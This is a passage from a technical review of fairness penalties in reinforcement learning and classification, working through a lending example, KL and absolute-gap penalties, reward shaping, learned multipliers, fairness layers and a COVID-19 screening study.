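    for each applicant, with group g and decision a:
        ratio = rate[0][a] / rate[1][a]
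        if g is 0:  f = -ln(ratio) / share[0]
        if g is 1:  f = ratio / share[1]
        reward = correct + lambda * (f - average f in group g)
    update the policy by a small step
```

*Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2022) gives a similar loop, which updates its running estimate after every step rather than every batch. The subtraction in the reward line matters when decisions affect who applies next. Both amounts for group 1 in the table are positive, so without the subtraction a lender could increase its reward by attracting applicants from group 1 and then rejecting them. With the subtraction, an approval in group 1 adds 2λ to the reward and a rejection adds −0.857λ, so the difference is still 2.857λ.

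Small groups and rare decisions produce very large rewards. If group 1 supplies only 20 of 220 applicants, approving one of them earns 15.7λ, while approving someone in group 0 loses 1.4λ. The derivative is correct, because one decision changes a small group's approval rate more, but it makes training noisy. Even when the groups are the same size, each approval in group 1 earns 120λ if that group's approval rate falls to 1% while group 0's stays at 60%. Designers can cap such rewards, but the agent then no longer maximises accuracy minus the exact KL penalty.

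### Adding a memory of past decisions

In the loop above, the training program has access to the groups' current rates but the policy does not. A designer can instead include the rates in the state, the information the policy uses to make each decision. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023), in *Remembering to Be Fair*, observe that fairness in a sequence of decisions often depends on its history, which the next applicant's file doesn't contain. If the state includes enough of that history, a penalty on the running rates becomes an ordinary reward that depends on the current state, so Bellman's equation applies again.

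Remembering every past decision is a problem because the number of possible histories keeps growing. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes gradually reducing the weight of old decisions, which keeps the memory bounded however long the system runs. For example, if the lender multiplies its old counts by 0.99 before adding each new decision, their total never exceeds 100.

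The memory of past decisions must still cover enough rounds. *Adapting Static Fairness to Sequential Decision-Making* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a bank that rejects one blue applicant and 100 red ones in one round, then approves 100 blue applicants and one red one in the next. The approval rates are equal within each round, so a penalty calculated round by round is zero. Over both rounds, however, the bank has approved 100 of 101 blue applicants and 1 of 101 red ones.

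A policy with such a memory can also accept one applicant and reject an identical one from the same group because of who applied before them, which may be hard to explain to the rejected applicant.

### Putting the term in the advantage or the loss

For a one-step lender, it makes little difference whether the per-decision term goes into the reward or the advantage. In the one-step case, the advantage is r − V(x), where V(x) is the predicted reward for applicant x (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2024, *Balancing the Scales*). If the fairness term is in the reward, V(x) includes the term's average for that applicant. Subtracting this average doesn't change the average gradient, because it is the same whether the lender approves or rejects.

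Over several steps, a later reward also counts towards earlier decisions, so the lender can learn that rejections today lead to penalties next year. But a term in the advantage affects only the decision that receives it, unless the designer calculates the term from long-run totals.

Xu and colleagues calculate it from long-run totals. For each group g they define a supply S, such as the total number of approvals over time, and a demand D, such as the total number of applicants. They penalise the squared difference between the groups' ratios S/D, with weight α, and differentiate to obtain

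$$A^{\text{fair}}=A-\alpha\sum_g \frac{\partial h}{\partial z_g}\left[\frac{A^S_g}{D_g}-\frac{S_g}{D_g^2}A^D_g\right].$$

Here z is S/D, h is the squared difference, and the two advantages inside the brackets estimate how much a decision raises the group's future supply and demand. With two groups, the program has to estimate four extra advantages. In the one-step example the demand term is zero, because a decision can't change who has already applied. Approving someone then lowers the reward by 1.2α in group 0 and raises it by 1.2α in group 1, so the effect is equally large in both groups, unlike with KL.

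Yu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Optimization with Advantage Regularization for Long-Term Fairness in Decision Systems*, add two simpler terms to PPO's advantage:

$$\beta_1\min(0,\omega-\Delta_t)+\beta_2\min(0,\Delta_t-\Delta_{t+1}).$$

Δ is the gap between groups and ω is a tolerated gap. Only when Δ exceeds ω, the β₁ term penalises the excess and the β₂ term penalises a decision that widens the gap. If ω is 0.05 and a decision widens the gap from 0.30 to 0.31, the terms are −0.25β₁ and −0.01β₂. The β₁ term is the same whatever the lender decides next, so its average effect in a plain policy gradient is zero, even though it looks more important. (This is only approximately true in PPO, which limits the size of each update.) The β₂ term therefore provides nearly all the useful information. When Yu and colleagues instead put a penalty on the gap in the reward, that penalty can count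 against earlier decisions that widened the gap.

They argue that their method avoids having to choose and justify weights in the reward. It still requires tuning ω and three weights, including the one on the original advantage, so that choice is now made outside the reward. In their simulations, the advantage version usually did at least as well as the reward version.

A penalty in the loss can avoid sampling noise, because the program can calculate the divergence from the policy's approval probabilities and differentiate it, as Kamishima and colleagues do for classifiers. It is probably the best choice for demographic parity with one-step decisions, because it gives the gradient that the per-decision rewards only estimate from sampled decisions. Once borrowers respond to decisions, the program would also have to differentiate through their behaviour, which it usually can't do.

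Part of the penalty in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* has zero gradient, because it depends on rewards that agents have already collected, which are fixed numbers by the time the program computes the loss. The paper reports that this part changed the agents' behaviour, but its formula alone doesn't explain how.

A KL term in a loss can also compare groups' features instead of their decisions. *FairNN* (2020) applies one to the features that a network learns from its inputs, which makes the groups harder to tell apart by those features.

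### Multiplying rewards by a group factor

Eshuijs and colleagues leave out the divergence and change the size of the accuracy reward. Their agent reads a short biography and guesses the person's profession, and it receives +1 or −1 multiplied by a factor that depends on the correct profession and the person's gender. One version of the factor is

$$W(a,g)=\frac{1}{2P(g\,|\,a)},$$

where a is the correct answer and P(g|a) is the share of people with that answer who belong to group g. In a profession where 90% of people are of one gender, the rewards are ±0.56 for the majority and ±5 for the minority. Supervised learning has long used the same idea, under the name of reweighting, by multiplying each example's loss.

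The factors depend on the training data and stay the same however the agent's decisions change, so they don't penalize unequal decisions. In the lending example, the factor for repayers is 0.75 in group 0 and 1.5 in group 1, and for defaulters it is 1.375 in group 0 and 0.786 in group 1. A lender that knows who will repay still earns the most reward by approving exactly those applicants, which leaves the gap of 0.30 between the groups' approval rates. The factors matter when the lender is uncertain. It should then approve applicants whose probability of repaying exceeds 0.65 in group 0 and 0.34 in group 1.

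### Why a fairness penalty is not reward shaping

Researchers often call a fairness penalty in the reward "reward shaping", and *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that the literature sometimes uses the phrase for any change to a reward. The strict sense is narrower. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which additions to a reward leave the best policy unchanged. In their solution, the designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds

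$$F=\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

when the agent moves from s to s′. The discount factor γ reduces the value of later rewards. Over T steps nearly everything cancels:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big)=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is bounded and γ is below 1, the term with Φ(s_T) fades away in a long run. What remains depends only on where the agent started, so no policy can gain from it. For runs that end, Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds the condition that the agent's actions must not affect the leftover term, and designers usually ensure this by setting the final potential to zero. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other addition may change the best policy, unless one knows more about the problem. (Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is also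 safe.)

The theorem explains the failure of a 1998 experiment described by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Researchers rewarded a program for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. If the reward had been based on a potential, the program would have lost as much reward by riding away from the goal as it gained by riding towards it.

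Shaping helps an agent find the policy that was already best, while a fairness penalty is meant to change which policy is best. In our example, the best lender approves only repayers when there is no penalty, but also approves some defaulters in group 1 under a KL penalty with λ = 0.5. Shaping can't produce this change in a one-step problem with a final potential of zero, because it adds the same term, −Φ(x), to the rewards for approval and rejection.

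When the state includes running group rates, a designer can reward the lender for reducing the divergence by adding λ(D(s) − γD(s′)) to the reward. This term is potential-based shaping with Φ = −λD, so the most accurate policy remains the best, however large λ is, provided that lending continues indefinitely and smoothing keeps D bounded. Leaving out γ and using λ(D(s) − D(s′)) does add a penalty of λ(1−γ)D(s′), but this is only 1% of λD(s′) when γ is 0.99. A designer who wants lasting equality should penalise the level of D at each step.

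Such a lender might still behave differently early in training. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) explains that PPO learns from individual steps and short sums of rewards, while the theorem concerns the total over a whole run. In a navigation task, one shaping term adds about 0.5 to the reward for stepping into lava, which ends the run, and about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. The shaping rewards cancel over the whole run, as the theorem requires, but the paper's analysis predicts more deaths while the policy is still close to random.

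### Which methods need to know an applicant's group?

All of these methods need group labels during training. *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics* formally assumes that these labels are available, and also that nobody changes group during training. Cimpean and colleagues drop the second assumption and record each person's group at the time of the decision, since a job applicant may be in an older age group when applying again.

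| Method | Where the term enters | Group labels in training | Group labels in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| One penalty per batch | Every reward in the batch | Everyone in the batch | None |
| Differentiated divergence | Reward for each decision | Every applicant | None |
| Running group rates | State and reward | Every applicant | Every applicant, indefinitely |
| Advantage term | Advantage | Every applicant | None |
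| Loss term | Loss | Every applicant | None |
| Group factors | Size of the accuracy reward | Every applicant, with the correct answer | None |

"None" applies only if the policy doesn't take the group as an input. The lender in Yu and colleagues' simulation sees each applicant's credit score and group, so it needs the group label for every decision, even though its fairness term is in the advantage. Equal opportunity also requires knowing whether each applicant, including those rejected, would have repaid. Cimpean and colleagues rely on simulators to supply these missing outcomes.

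If the lender can't see the group when it decides, the per-decision rewards still influence it, but only because the rest of the application carries information about the group. Suppose a fraction w of the applicants with a certain kind of file belong to group 1. At the rates in our example, the fairness term favours approving all of them when 2.857w exceeds 2.506(1−w), that is, when w is above about 47%. Someone from group 0 whose file looks typical of group 1 will benefit, while someone from group 1 whose file doesn't may be worse off than without the penalty.

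## How much accuracy does the penalty cost, and how should its weight be set?

A lender that can identify every repayer starts by approving 60% of group 0 and 30% of group 1. It can narrow this gap only by rejecting repayers in group 0 or approving defaulters in group 1, and every such decision is a mistake. If it approves a share p of group 0 and q of group 1, and the groups are equally large, its accuracy is

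$$\text{Acc}=1-\tfrac12(0.6-p)-\tfrac12(q-0.3)=0.85+\tfrac12(p-q).$$

Removing each percentage point of the gap between groups lowers accuracy by half a point, and removing the whole gap lowers it by 15 points. The penalty weight determines how much of the gap the lender removes.

With a KL penalty the lender maximises 0.85 + ½(p−q) − λ·KL(group 0 ‖ group 1). Raising q by a small amount costs half that amount in accuracy, so it pays only if

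$$\lambda\,\frac{p-q}{q(1-q)}>\tfrac12,$$

where the fraction is the rate at which KL falls as q rises. Lowering p pays only if

$$\lambda\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right]>\tfrac12.$$

At the starting rates the fraction in the first condition is 0.3/0.21, so nothing changes until λ reaches 0.35. The lender then begins to approve defaulters in group 1. This narrows the gap and so weakens the case for rejecting repayers in group 0, which the lender starts to do only when λ is about 0.82. Beyond that point both conditions hold as equalities. Writing c for 1/(2λ), their solution is

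$$q=\frac1c-\frac1{e^c-1},\qquad p=q+c\,q(1-q).$$

| λ | Group 0 approved | Group 1 approved | Gap | KL | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 or less | 60.0% | 30.0% | 30.0 points | 0.192 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 36.8% | 23.2 points | 0.111 | 96.6% |
| 1 | 58.3% | 45.9% | 12.4 points | 0.031 | 91.2% |
| 2 | 54.2% | 47.9% | 6.2 points | 0.008 | 88.1% |
| 5 | 51.7% | 49.2% | 2.5 points | 0.001 | 86.2% |
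| No limit | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 | 0 | 85.0% |

The order of the groups in the KL divergence affects whom the penalty harms. If the designer puts group 1 first, a weight of 0.5 gives approval rates of 58.2% and 33.9%, and some repayers in group 0 are denied loans they would have received at the same weight with group 0 first.

### Exact and inexact penalties

With a penalty on the absolute gap, the lender's score is instead 0.85 + (½ − λ) times the gap. This is linear in the gap, so the lender keeps the whole gap of 30 points when λ is below 0.5 and removes it entirely when λ is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every gap from 0 to 30 points gives the same score.

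In optimisation theory, an exact penalty is one that enforces its condition completely at some finite weight. The absolute gap is exact in this example and KL is not. KL's pull weakens as the gap δ closes (KL is about 2δ² when approval rates are near 50%), while each point of gap is always worth half a point of accuracy. The two balance at

$$\delta\approx\frac{1}{8\lambda}.$$

Each doubling of the weight halves the gap, but no weight removes it entirely. A gap of one percentage point requires a weight of about 12.5.

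The KL penalty also determines which common approval rate the lender ends at, while the absolute gap does not. Accuracy is 85% at any common rate between 30% and 60%, and training with KL leads to 50% because KL penalises a given gap least there. With the absolute gap, training could end at 30%, where half of group 0's repayers are refused, or at 60%, where three in seven of group 1's defaulters receive loans. These outcomes are very different for the applicants, but they score the same under the objective. A designer who prefers one of them should build that preference into the reward, for instance by penalising a default more than a lost customer.

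### When equality costs little

The 15-point loss of accuracy comes from the difference in repayment rates. If the rates were 60% and 55%, equality would reduce this lender's accuracy by 2.5 points. The loss also depends on group sizes, because changing decisions about the smaller group closes the gap with the fewest errors. If group 1 supplied only 20 of 220 applicants, the lender could reach equality by approving 60% of them. Overall accuracy would fall by 2.7 points, but accuracy within group 1 would fall by 30. A small drop in overall accuracy can therefore mean a large drop for the people the penalty was meant to help, who may end up with loans they can't repay.

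Assuming perfect foresight also overstates the accuracy usually lost in the first steps. A real lender is unsure about many applicants, and approving someone with a 45% chance of repaying, instead of rejecting them, lowers expected accuracy by only 0.10 of a decision, compared with one whole decision for a certain defaulter. When many applicants are close to the cut-off, even a small penalty will change some decisions, and this reduces accuracy very little.

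Sometimes the penalty doesn't reduce accuracy, because the original policy could have been better. A badly trained policy lies below the trade-off frontier, which contains only policies that can't gain fairness without losing accuracy, or the reverse. Extra training with a penalty can improve both, as the KL penalty that Baharlouei and colleagues tested on four groups did at small weights. But better training without a penalty might have raised accuracy further, so such a result doesn't show that fairness can generally be gained without losing accuracy.

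### When the records are wrong

Accuracy in these calculations means agreement with the lender's records. Suppose that 60% of group 1 would repay, just as in group 0, but the records list half of those repayers as defaulters. The recorded repayment rates are still 60% and 30%. A lender that matches the records perfectly has a measured accuracy of 100% but a true accuracy of 85%. If it instead approves exactly the true repayers, the two groups' approval rates become equal, and true accuracy rises to 100% even though measured accuracy falls to 85%.

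In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) develop this argument, treating fairness constraints as a way to find a more accurate classifier when the data misrepresent one group and describe the other correctly. A constraint normally makes the solution to an optimisation problem worse. But if the objective is skewed, a constraint can stop the optimiser from choosing a less accurate classifier that scores better on that objective.

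The lender example shows how this can work with equal opportunity. Suppose that repayers' files look different from defaulters' files, and that the records mislabel a random 60% of group 1's repayers as defaulters. Most of group 1's good files are then recorded as defaults, so the policy that best fits the records rejects the entire group. This policy violates equal opportunity because it approves all of group 0's repayers and none of group 1's. The lender can detect this violation from the records because the group 1 repayers they identify are a random sample of all repayers in that group. The constraint makes the lender treat good files alike in both groups. Because group 0's records are correct, approving all good files fits the records better than rejecting them all, so the lender adopts the right policy.

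Biased labels are not enough for the argument to hold, however. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extend it to arbitrary data distributions and types of classifier. They prove that equal opportunity constraints recover the most accurate classifier if that classifier is fair and robust on the true data and the amount of bias meets certain conditions. If the true repayment rates are 60% and 30%, the most accurate lender violates demographic parity, and no parity penalty will recover it.

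The lender can't tell from the records alone which situation it is in. Recorded rates of 60% and 30% are compatible with parity lowering accuracy by 15 points or raising it by 15. The lender needs evidence of how the labels arose, which it could get, for example, by lending to a random sample of the applicants whom the policy would reject. Without such evidence, the claim that the labels are biased is a hypothesis about how the penalty affects accuracy, and a designer should not treat it as a reason to ignore the measured loss.

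### What a weight of 1 means

A penalty weight is meaningful only relative to the scales of the reward and the penalty. If the lender earns 100 for each correct decision instead of 1, every λ in the table must be 100 times larger to have the same effect. If the designer adds up accuracy rewards over 1,000 decisions but subtracts the penalty only once at the end, λ must be 1,000 times larger than if the rewards were averaged per decision. For small gaps, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about a quarter of KL, so it needs about four times the weight. The base of the logarithm also matters, because KL in bits is 1.44 times KL in nats.

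Group sizes can unintentionally change a penalty's effective weight. In *Online augmented plug-in inference for multi-group fair prediction*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) add a penalty to a classifier's loss that sums the squared deviation of each group's mean score from the overall mean, multiplied by the square of that group's share of the population. For two groups, the penalty is 2s²(1−s)² times the squared gap between their means, where s is one group's share. That factor is 0.125 for equal groups and 0.014 for groups of 200 and 20, so the same λ penalizes the same gap about nine times less in the second case.

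Shi and colleagues also point out that changing λ changes the quantities that the model's coefficients estimate. Their confidence intervals assume a weight fixed in advance, so they aren't valid if a designer tries ten weights and reports the one that looked best.

Choosing a weight by its results is therefore more useful, because a bank's managers or a regulator can discuss "a gap of 6 points and an accuracy of 88%" but not λ = 2.

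### Sweeping over weights

Designers usually train the policy at several weights, such as 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 and 10, and measure accuracy and the gap between groups on applicants who were not in the training data. They then choose a weight based on the results, often the smallest one that keeps the gap within a limit. Tests on medical data have also compared results across a range of weights.

This last rule can select a weight that passed by luck, because the measured gap includes sampling error and the smallest weight that passes is more likely than the others to have done so by chance. With 200 validation applicants in one group and 20 in the other, and approval rates near 50%, the standard error of the gap is about 12 percentage points, which is too large to verify a five-point limit. Reducing the standard error to one point takes about 5,000 people in each group.

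Choosing the smallest penalty weight that satisfies a fairness limit on validation data can still lead to large violations on new data. Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, tested this rule with regressions on 32 artificial datasets, limiting the difference between the groups' average predictions. Models trained with the penalty frequently broke the limit on new data. In one setting there were eleven violations, of which seven had a gap at least seven times the target and four had a gap more than fifteen times the target.

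### Constraints and learned multipliers

A designer who already knows what gap is acceptable can state it as a constraint and let the training program find the weight. In this setting the weight is called a multiplier. After each round of training, the program updates it by

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\left(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(D-\varepsilon)\right),$$

where D is the current divergence, ε is the limit and η is a step size. The multiplier rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under.

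Suppose the lender's limit is a KL of 0.005, which guarantees a gap of at most five points. The lender starts with λ = 0 and a KL of 0.192. With a step size of 1, the first update raises λ to 0.187, which changes no decisions. The second raises it to 0.374, and the lender begins to approve some defaulters in group 1. After that, λ rises by smaller and smaller amounts until it settles near 2.5, where the gap is five points and accuracy is 87.5%. If the reward were multiplied by 100, the updates would bring λ to about 250 without anyone having to calculate it, although the designer would want larger steps.

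*Position* (2025) argues for constraints over fixed penalties throughout deep learning, partly on the grounds that a step size is easier to tune than a penalty coefficient. The step size affects only how the program reaches the solution, while the coefficient determines which problem it solves. Searching over coefficients also requires repeated training, whereas a learned multiplier can reach the target in one run.

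In the paper's experiments, fixed coefficients spanning six orders of magnitude all missed the 70% target for the constrained quantity. The coefficient that came closest while satisfying the constraint gave 74% accuracy, compared with 84% for the learned multiplier. A finer sweep might have come closer but would have taken more training runs.

Training with a learned multiplier may not converge. In the lender example, the best policy has a gap of 30 points when λ is below 0.5 and no gap when λ is above 0.5. If the absolute gap is limited to five points, the multiplier may hover around 0.5 while the policy jumps between these two outcomes. *Position* gives another example that fails to converge under the plain method, which takes gradient steps on the policy and the multiplier together. *Position* fixes this by making the multiplier respond to the current violation as well as the accumulated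 total.

A constraint may also be impossible to satisfy, in which case the multiplier keeps rising forever, whereas a fixed penalty always produces some compromise. *Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) proves that demographic parity is unattainable in some decision processes. If parity concerns only how often loans are offered, a lender can always achieve it by ignoring the applications and approving everyone with the same probability.

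### Policies that no weight selects

Some good policies never win at any fixed weight. Suppose the lender has to choose among three policies:

| Policy | Accuracy | Gap | Score with an absolute-gap penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0.30 | 1 − 0.30λ |
| B | 90% | 0.15 | 0.90 − 0.15λ |
| C | 85% | 0 | 0.85 |

B beats A only when λ is above 0.67 and beats C only when λ is below 0.33, so a sweep over λ will never find B, even though it is the most accurate policy with a gap of at most 0.20. The sweep misses B because B lies below the straight line from A to C on a plot of accuracy against the gap, and a weighted sum can select only points on or above such lines. *Position* proves that no coefficient recovers the constrained solution in a similar example. A multiplier that keeps adjusting may recover it by pushing the policy back whenever it drifts towards either extreme.

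Changing the penalty can also help. With a penalty on the squared gap, B gets the highest reward for any λ between about 1.5 and 2.2. The KL penalty behaves much like a squared-gap penalty, which is why it could reach every intermediate gap in the first table while the absolute-gap penalty reached only the two ends. But designers seldom know the frontier's shape before training, so they can't be sure a given penalty will reach all of it.

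The lender can also randomise. If it tosses a coin for each applicant to decide whether to follow A or C, its accuracy is 92.5% and its gap is 0.15, which is better than B. Wen and colleagues prove that the best policy under demographic parity may have to be random, whereas an ordinary decision process always has a best policy that is deterministic. For small problems, they find the best policy exactly with a linear program whose unknowns are the long-run frequencies of each decision in each situation. The total reward and the groups' approval rates are linear in these frequencies, so parity adds only a few linear equations, and a standard solver finishes in polynomial time. The method requires a finite list of situations and a sensitive attribute that never changes. Their method for larger problems allows a small gap and may find a policy that is only locally best.

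A bank may find it hard to justify a coin toss to an applicant who was rejected because of it. This is a reason to accept B's lower accuracy, but an objective that includes only accuracy and the gap between groups does not account for it.

The constraints of Deng and colleagues apply at every step of a lending process and are harder to compute. Optimisation problems with quadratic constraints, like theirs, are in general NP-hard, so they solve relaxed versions with commercial software. They also require the lender to give every type of applicant a small minimum chance of approval, which shrinks as learning goes on. Without this minimum, the lender might never learn how some types of applicant respond to a loan.

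### Letting stakeholders choose from several policies

Cimpean and colleagues train one network to follow many trade-offs, so that stakeholders can choose among finished policies. At the start of a run, the user gives the network a target total for performance and for each kind of fairness, along with the number of decisions remaining. After each decision, the program subtracts what has been achieved from those targets. Users still have to choose the fairness measures before training.

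One of their two tests concerned simulated credit card transactions from two continents. The agent decided which customers had to authenticate themselves again. It earned points for genuine transactions and lost them for fraud, and the best agent trained on performance alone earned 906. Four of the policies listed for this test show what a stakeholder might choose between:

| Policy | Reward given up | Total parity gap | Total equal-opportunity gap |
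|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 25.6 | 42.3 |
| 2 | 41 | 9.6 | 60.3 |
| 3 | 125 | 9.0 | 39.8 |
| 4 | 198 | 6.2 | 30.4 |

The gaps are totals over a run of up to 1,000 transactions, and the reward given up is measured relative to policy 1. Policy 2 removes more than 60% of the parity gap and gives up 41 points of reward, about 5% of policy 1's 906, but it widens the gap in equal opportunity. Policy 4 is the fairest on both measures but gives up almost five times as much reward as policy 2. Optimizing a single weighted sum would have produced only one of these policies.

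The other test, in which the agent built a team of 100 employees from simulated Belgian applicants, was less encouraging. The maximum reward was 46.5. The ten listed policies that balanced performance, parity between men and women, and similar treatment of similar individuals fell short of it by 20.9 to 49.0 points, so even the best lost 45% of the maximum. Cimpean and colleagues tried four combinations of objectives in this way, and the smallest loss across all four was 37%. They nevertheless describe the loss of performance in their experiments as minor.

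There was also little inequality between men and women to remove. The policies trained for performance alone had total parity gaps of 1.1 to 8.2 over a run of 1,000 decisions, or less than one percentage point per decision. One of them reached almost the maximum reward with a gap of 1.1, while the best-performing of the ten balanced policies lost 20.9 points and had a gap of 1.3. The balanced policy did treat similar individuals more alike, improving the score on that measure from −135 to −77.

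That goal may account for much of the loss, but probably not all. When Cimpean and colleagues trained for performance and parity alone, the listed policies still lost at least 16.9 points. The network seems to have missed some good policies while learning many at once, so these losses don't reliably measure how much performance must be given up for parity. A menu is useful only if its policies are close to the real frontier. A simple check is to include the policies trained on performance alone and see whether any of them beats the others on every measure.

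### Adjusting a finished policy

The method in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, which adjusts a trained policy's decisions without retraining it, multiplies the policy's probability for each action by an exponential factor:

$$\pi'(a)\propto\pi(a)\,e^{\lambda f(a)}.$$

Here f(a) is a separately trained estimate of how much action a would improve fairness, given the rewards so far. Setting λ to 0 restores the original policy.

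The paper's experiments measure balance between objectives, such as the harvests of four crops, not differences between groups of people. In the crop test, a policy trained with PPO earned a total reward of 700, nearly all of it from one crop. The adjustment took little compute, raised the total to 804, and lowered the coefficient of variation, a measure of imbalance, from 1.00 to 0.88. Since both figures improved, the original policy must have been below the frontier of best possible trade-offs. But most of the imbalance remained, and the worst-off crop still earned only 0.03. A version of PPO trained for balance from the start earned 52 from its worst crop and had a coefficient of variation of 0.28, but its total reward was 483.

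Judging from the formula, one reason may be that multiplying a tiny probability by a moderate factor leaves it small, so the method can't easily promote an action that the original policy almost never takes. Lending raises a further problem because the method rescales the fairness scores at each decision to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With only two options, approve and reject, the rescaled scores are always +1 and −1, so the method would favor the fairer option as strongly for a negligible gain in fairness as for a large one. A designer who wanted to use the method for loans would have to drop or change this step.

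### Building the limit into the network

Troxell and colleagues propose a final layer that makes violations impossible for the quantity it controls. The layer receives the network's raw scores for a batch of people and replaces them with the closest set of scores that satisfies the limit. If the difference between two groups' average scores exceeds the limit by e, the closest solution moves everyone in a group by the same amount:

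$$\text{group 0: } -e\,\frac{n_1}{n_0+n_1},\qquad \text{group 1: } +e\,\frac{n_0}{n_0+n_1}.$$

The smaller group moves further. During training, the program passes gradients through this layer, so the network learns to make good predictions after the correction.

They compared the layer with three alternatives: a penalty with a weight chosen on validation data, a penalty with a very large weight, and a projection, which applies the same correction to a network trained without regard to fairness. In a test on loans to small businesses, repeated on 25 random splits of the data, the layer, the projection and the large penalty all met the limits. The layer ranked borrowers about 1.5% better than the projection. The large penalty made the network predict the same class for every business.

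The second test used the wages of 1,200 employees. Its ten constraints required the average prediction error to be almost zero for both groups in each of five pairs, such as men and women or managers and non-managers.

| Method | Constraints satisfied | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty, λ = 0.01 | 1 of 10 | 0.0827 |
| Penalty, λ = 1 | 1 of 10 | 0.0924 |
| Penalty, λ = 10 | 9 of 10 | 0.0938 |
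| Penalty, λ = 100 | 10 of 10 | 0.0933 |
| Projection after training | 10 of 10 | 0.0838 |
| Fairness layer | 10 of 10 | 0.0834 |

Only the largest penalty weight satisfied all the constraints, and its error was about 12% higher than the layer's. Raising λ from 0.01 to 1 increased the error without satisfying any more constraints. The layer was not noticeably better than the projection. Troxell and colleagues object that the projection makes the process less transparent because it lowered the predicted wages of 319 employees after training. But their layer also corrects raw scores, and the main difference is that nobody sees a separate earlier prediction. The constraints in this test use employees' true wages, so a company could not apply them in this form to people whose wages it doesn't know.

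The methods differed most in accuracy on photographs, where five kinds of network had to recognise smiles or tell whether a person was over 30. On smiles, the layer was 81% to 92% accurate and the projection 81% to 89%, but both penalties scored 50%, no better than guessing. The comparison put penalties at a disadvantage because the groups' average scores had to agree to within 0.001 for smiles and 0.0001 for age, so validation selected very large weights. A designer who would accept a gap of a few percentage points can learn little from this comparison about penalties with moderate weights.

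The layer had the lowest error on 22 to 27 of the 32 artificial datasets, depending on batch sizes. With large batches, it did worse on six to eight datasets that also confined predictions to a narrow range. Troxell and colleagues suspect that such a narrow range makes the network hard to train, and that correcting the network after training may avoid the problem.

The guarantee applies to average scores, but the designer may not care about those. Suppose the perfect lender gives every repayer a score of 1 and every defaulter 0, and approves anyone above 0.5. The average score is 0.6 in group 0 and 0.3 in group 1. If the groups are the same size and the gap between averages is limited to 0.01, the layer lowers every score in group 0 by 0.145 and raises every score in group 1 by the same amount. The averages now satisfy the limit, but no score has crossed 0.5, so the approval rates are still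 60% and 30%. Troxell and colleagues acknowledge that averages are a stand-in for decisions in classification. The guarantee would cover expected approval rates if the layer also kept scores between 0 and 1 and the lender used them as probabilities of approval.

The layer also requires each person's group as an input whenever it makes predictions, and one person's score depends on who else is in the batch. In small batches, groups can look different by chance, and enforcing the limit on every batch would then distort predictions. Troxell and colleagues address this with a multiplier that keeps changing after training, rising after a batch that exceeds the limit and falling after one that does not. They prove that the average gap within batches, weighted by batch size, falls to the limit or below in the long run. A single batch may still exceed the limit, as may the gap over all applicants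 if the mix of groups varies from batch to batch.

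## What have tests on classification and medical data found?

Searches of the machine-learning and medical literature up to December 2026 found no published test of the exact reward described so far, which is a policy's accuracy minus λ times the KL divergence between two groups' decisions. They found only tests of related methods. Several test changing the size of the reward for members of small groups, one tests rewarding entropy, and one tests adding a cross-entropy term to a loss. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about a KL penalty.

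### Screening patients for COVID-19

Yang and colleagues trained their screening program on the blood tests and vital signs of 18,687 emergency patients in Oxford, then tested it on 38,964 patients in Portsmouth, Birmingham and Bedfordshire. The program earned a reward for each correct answer, inversely proportional to the size of the patient's ethnic group in the training data. It lost an amount for each wrong answer, inversely proportional to the number of training patients with the same COVID-19 status. Only 11% of the training patients were infected, so the program lost much more for missing an infection than for raising a false alarm. The reward doesn't compare the groups' decisions, so it isn't a divergence penalty.

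Missing an infection also ended the training run, which cut off all later rewards. The researchers added this rule so that the program's decisions would have consequences, as they do in ordinary reinforcement learning. But they used a discount factor of 0.1, which makes all later rewards together worth only about a ninth of one immediate reward, so the task was close to a one-step problem.

Yang and colleagues measured fairness by equalized odds. They calculated the standard deviation of the true-positive rate across ethnic groups, which is zero when the groups' rates are equal, and did the same for the false-positive rate. They set each program's cut-off to catch about 90% of infections. The table gives our averages over the three test sites. AUROC is the probability that a program ranks a random infected patient above a random uninfected one.

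| Method | Spread of true-positive rates | Spread of false-positive rates | False alarms per 1,000 uninfected patients | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, fairness reward | 0.045 | 0.029 | 408 | 0.869 |
| Reinforcement learning, no fairness reward | 0.086 | 0.044 | 425 | 0.857 |
| Adversarial network | 0.041 | 0.033 | 330 | 0.881 |
| Ordinary neural network | 0.065 | 0.040 | 300 | 0.885 |
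| Neural network with group weights | 0.061 | 0.042 | 264 | 0.887 |

The fairness reward seems to have worked. It cut the spread of true-positive rates across groups by almost half and the spread of false-positive rates by a third, and AUROC rose slightly. The loss of accuracy came from using reinforcement learning rather than from the fairness reward, since an ordinary neural network with no fairness adjustment ranked patients better than either reinforcement learner.

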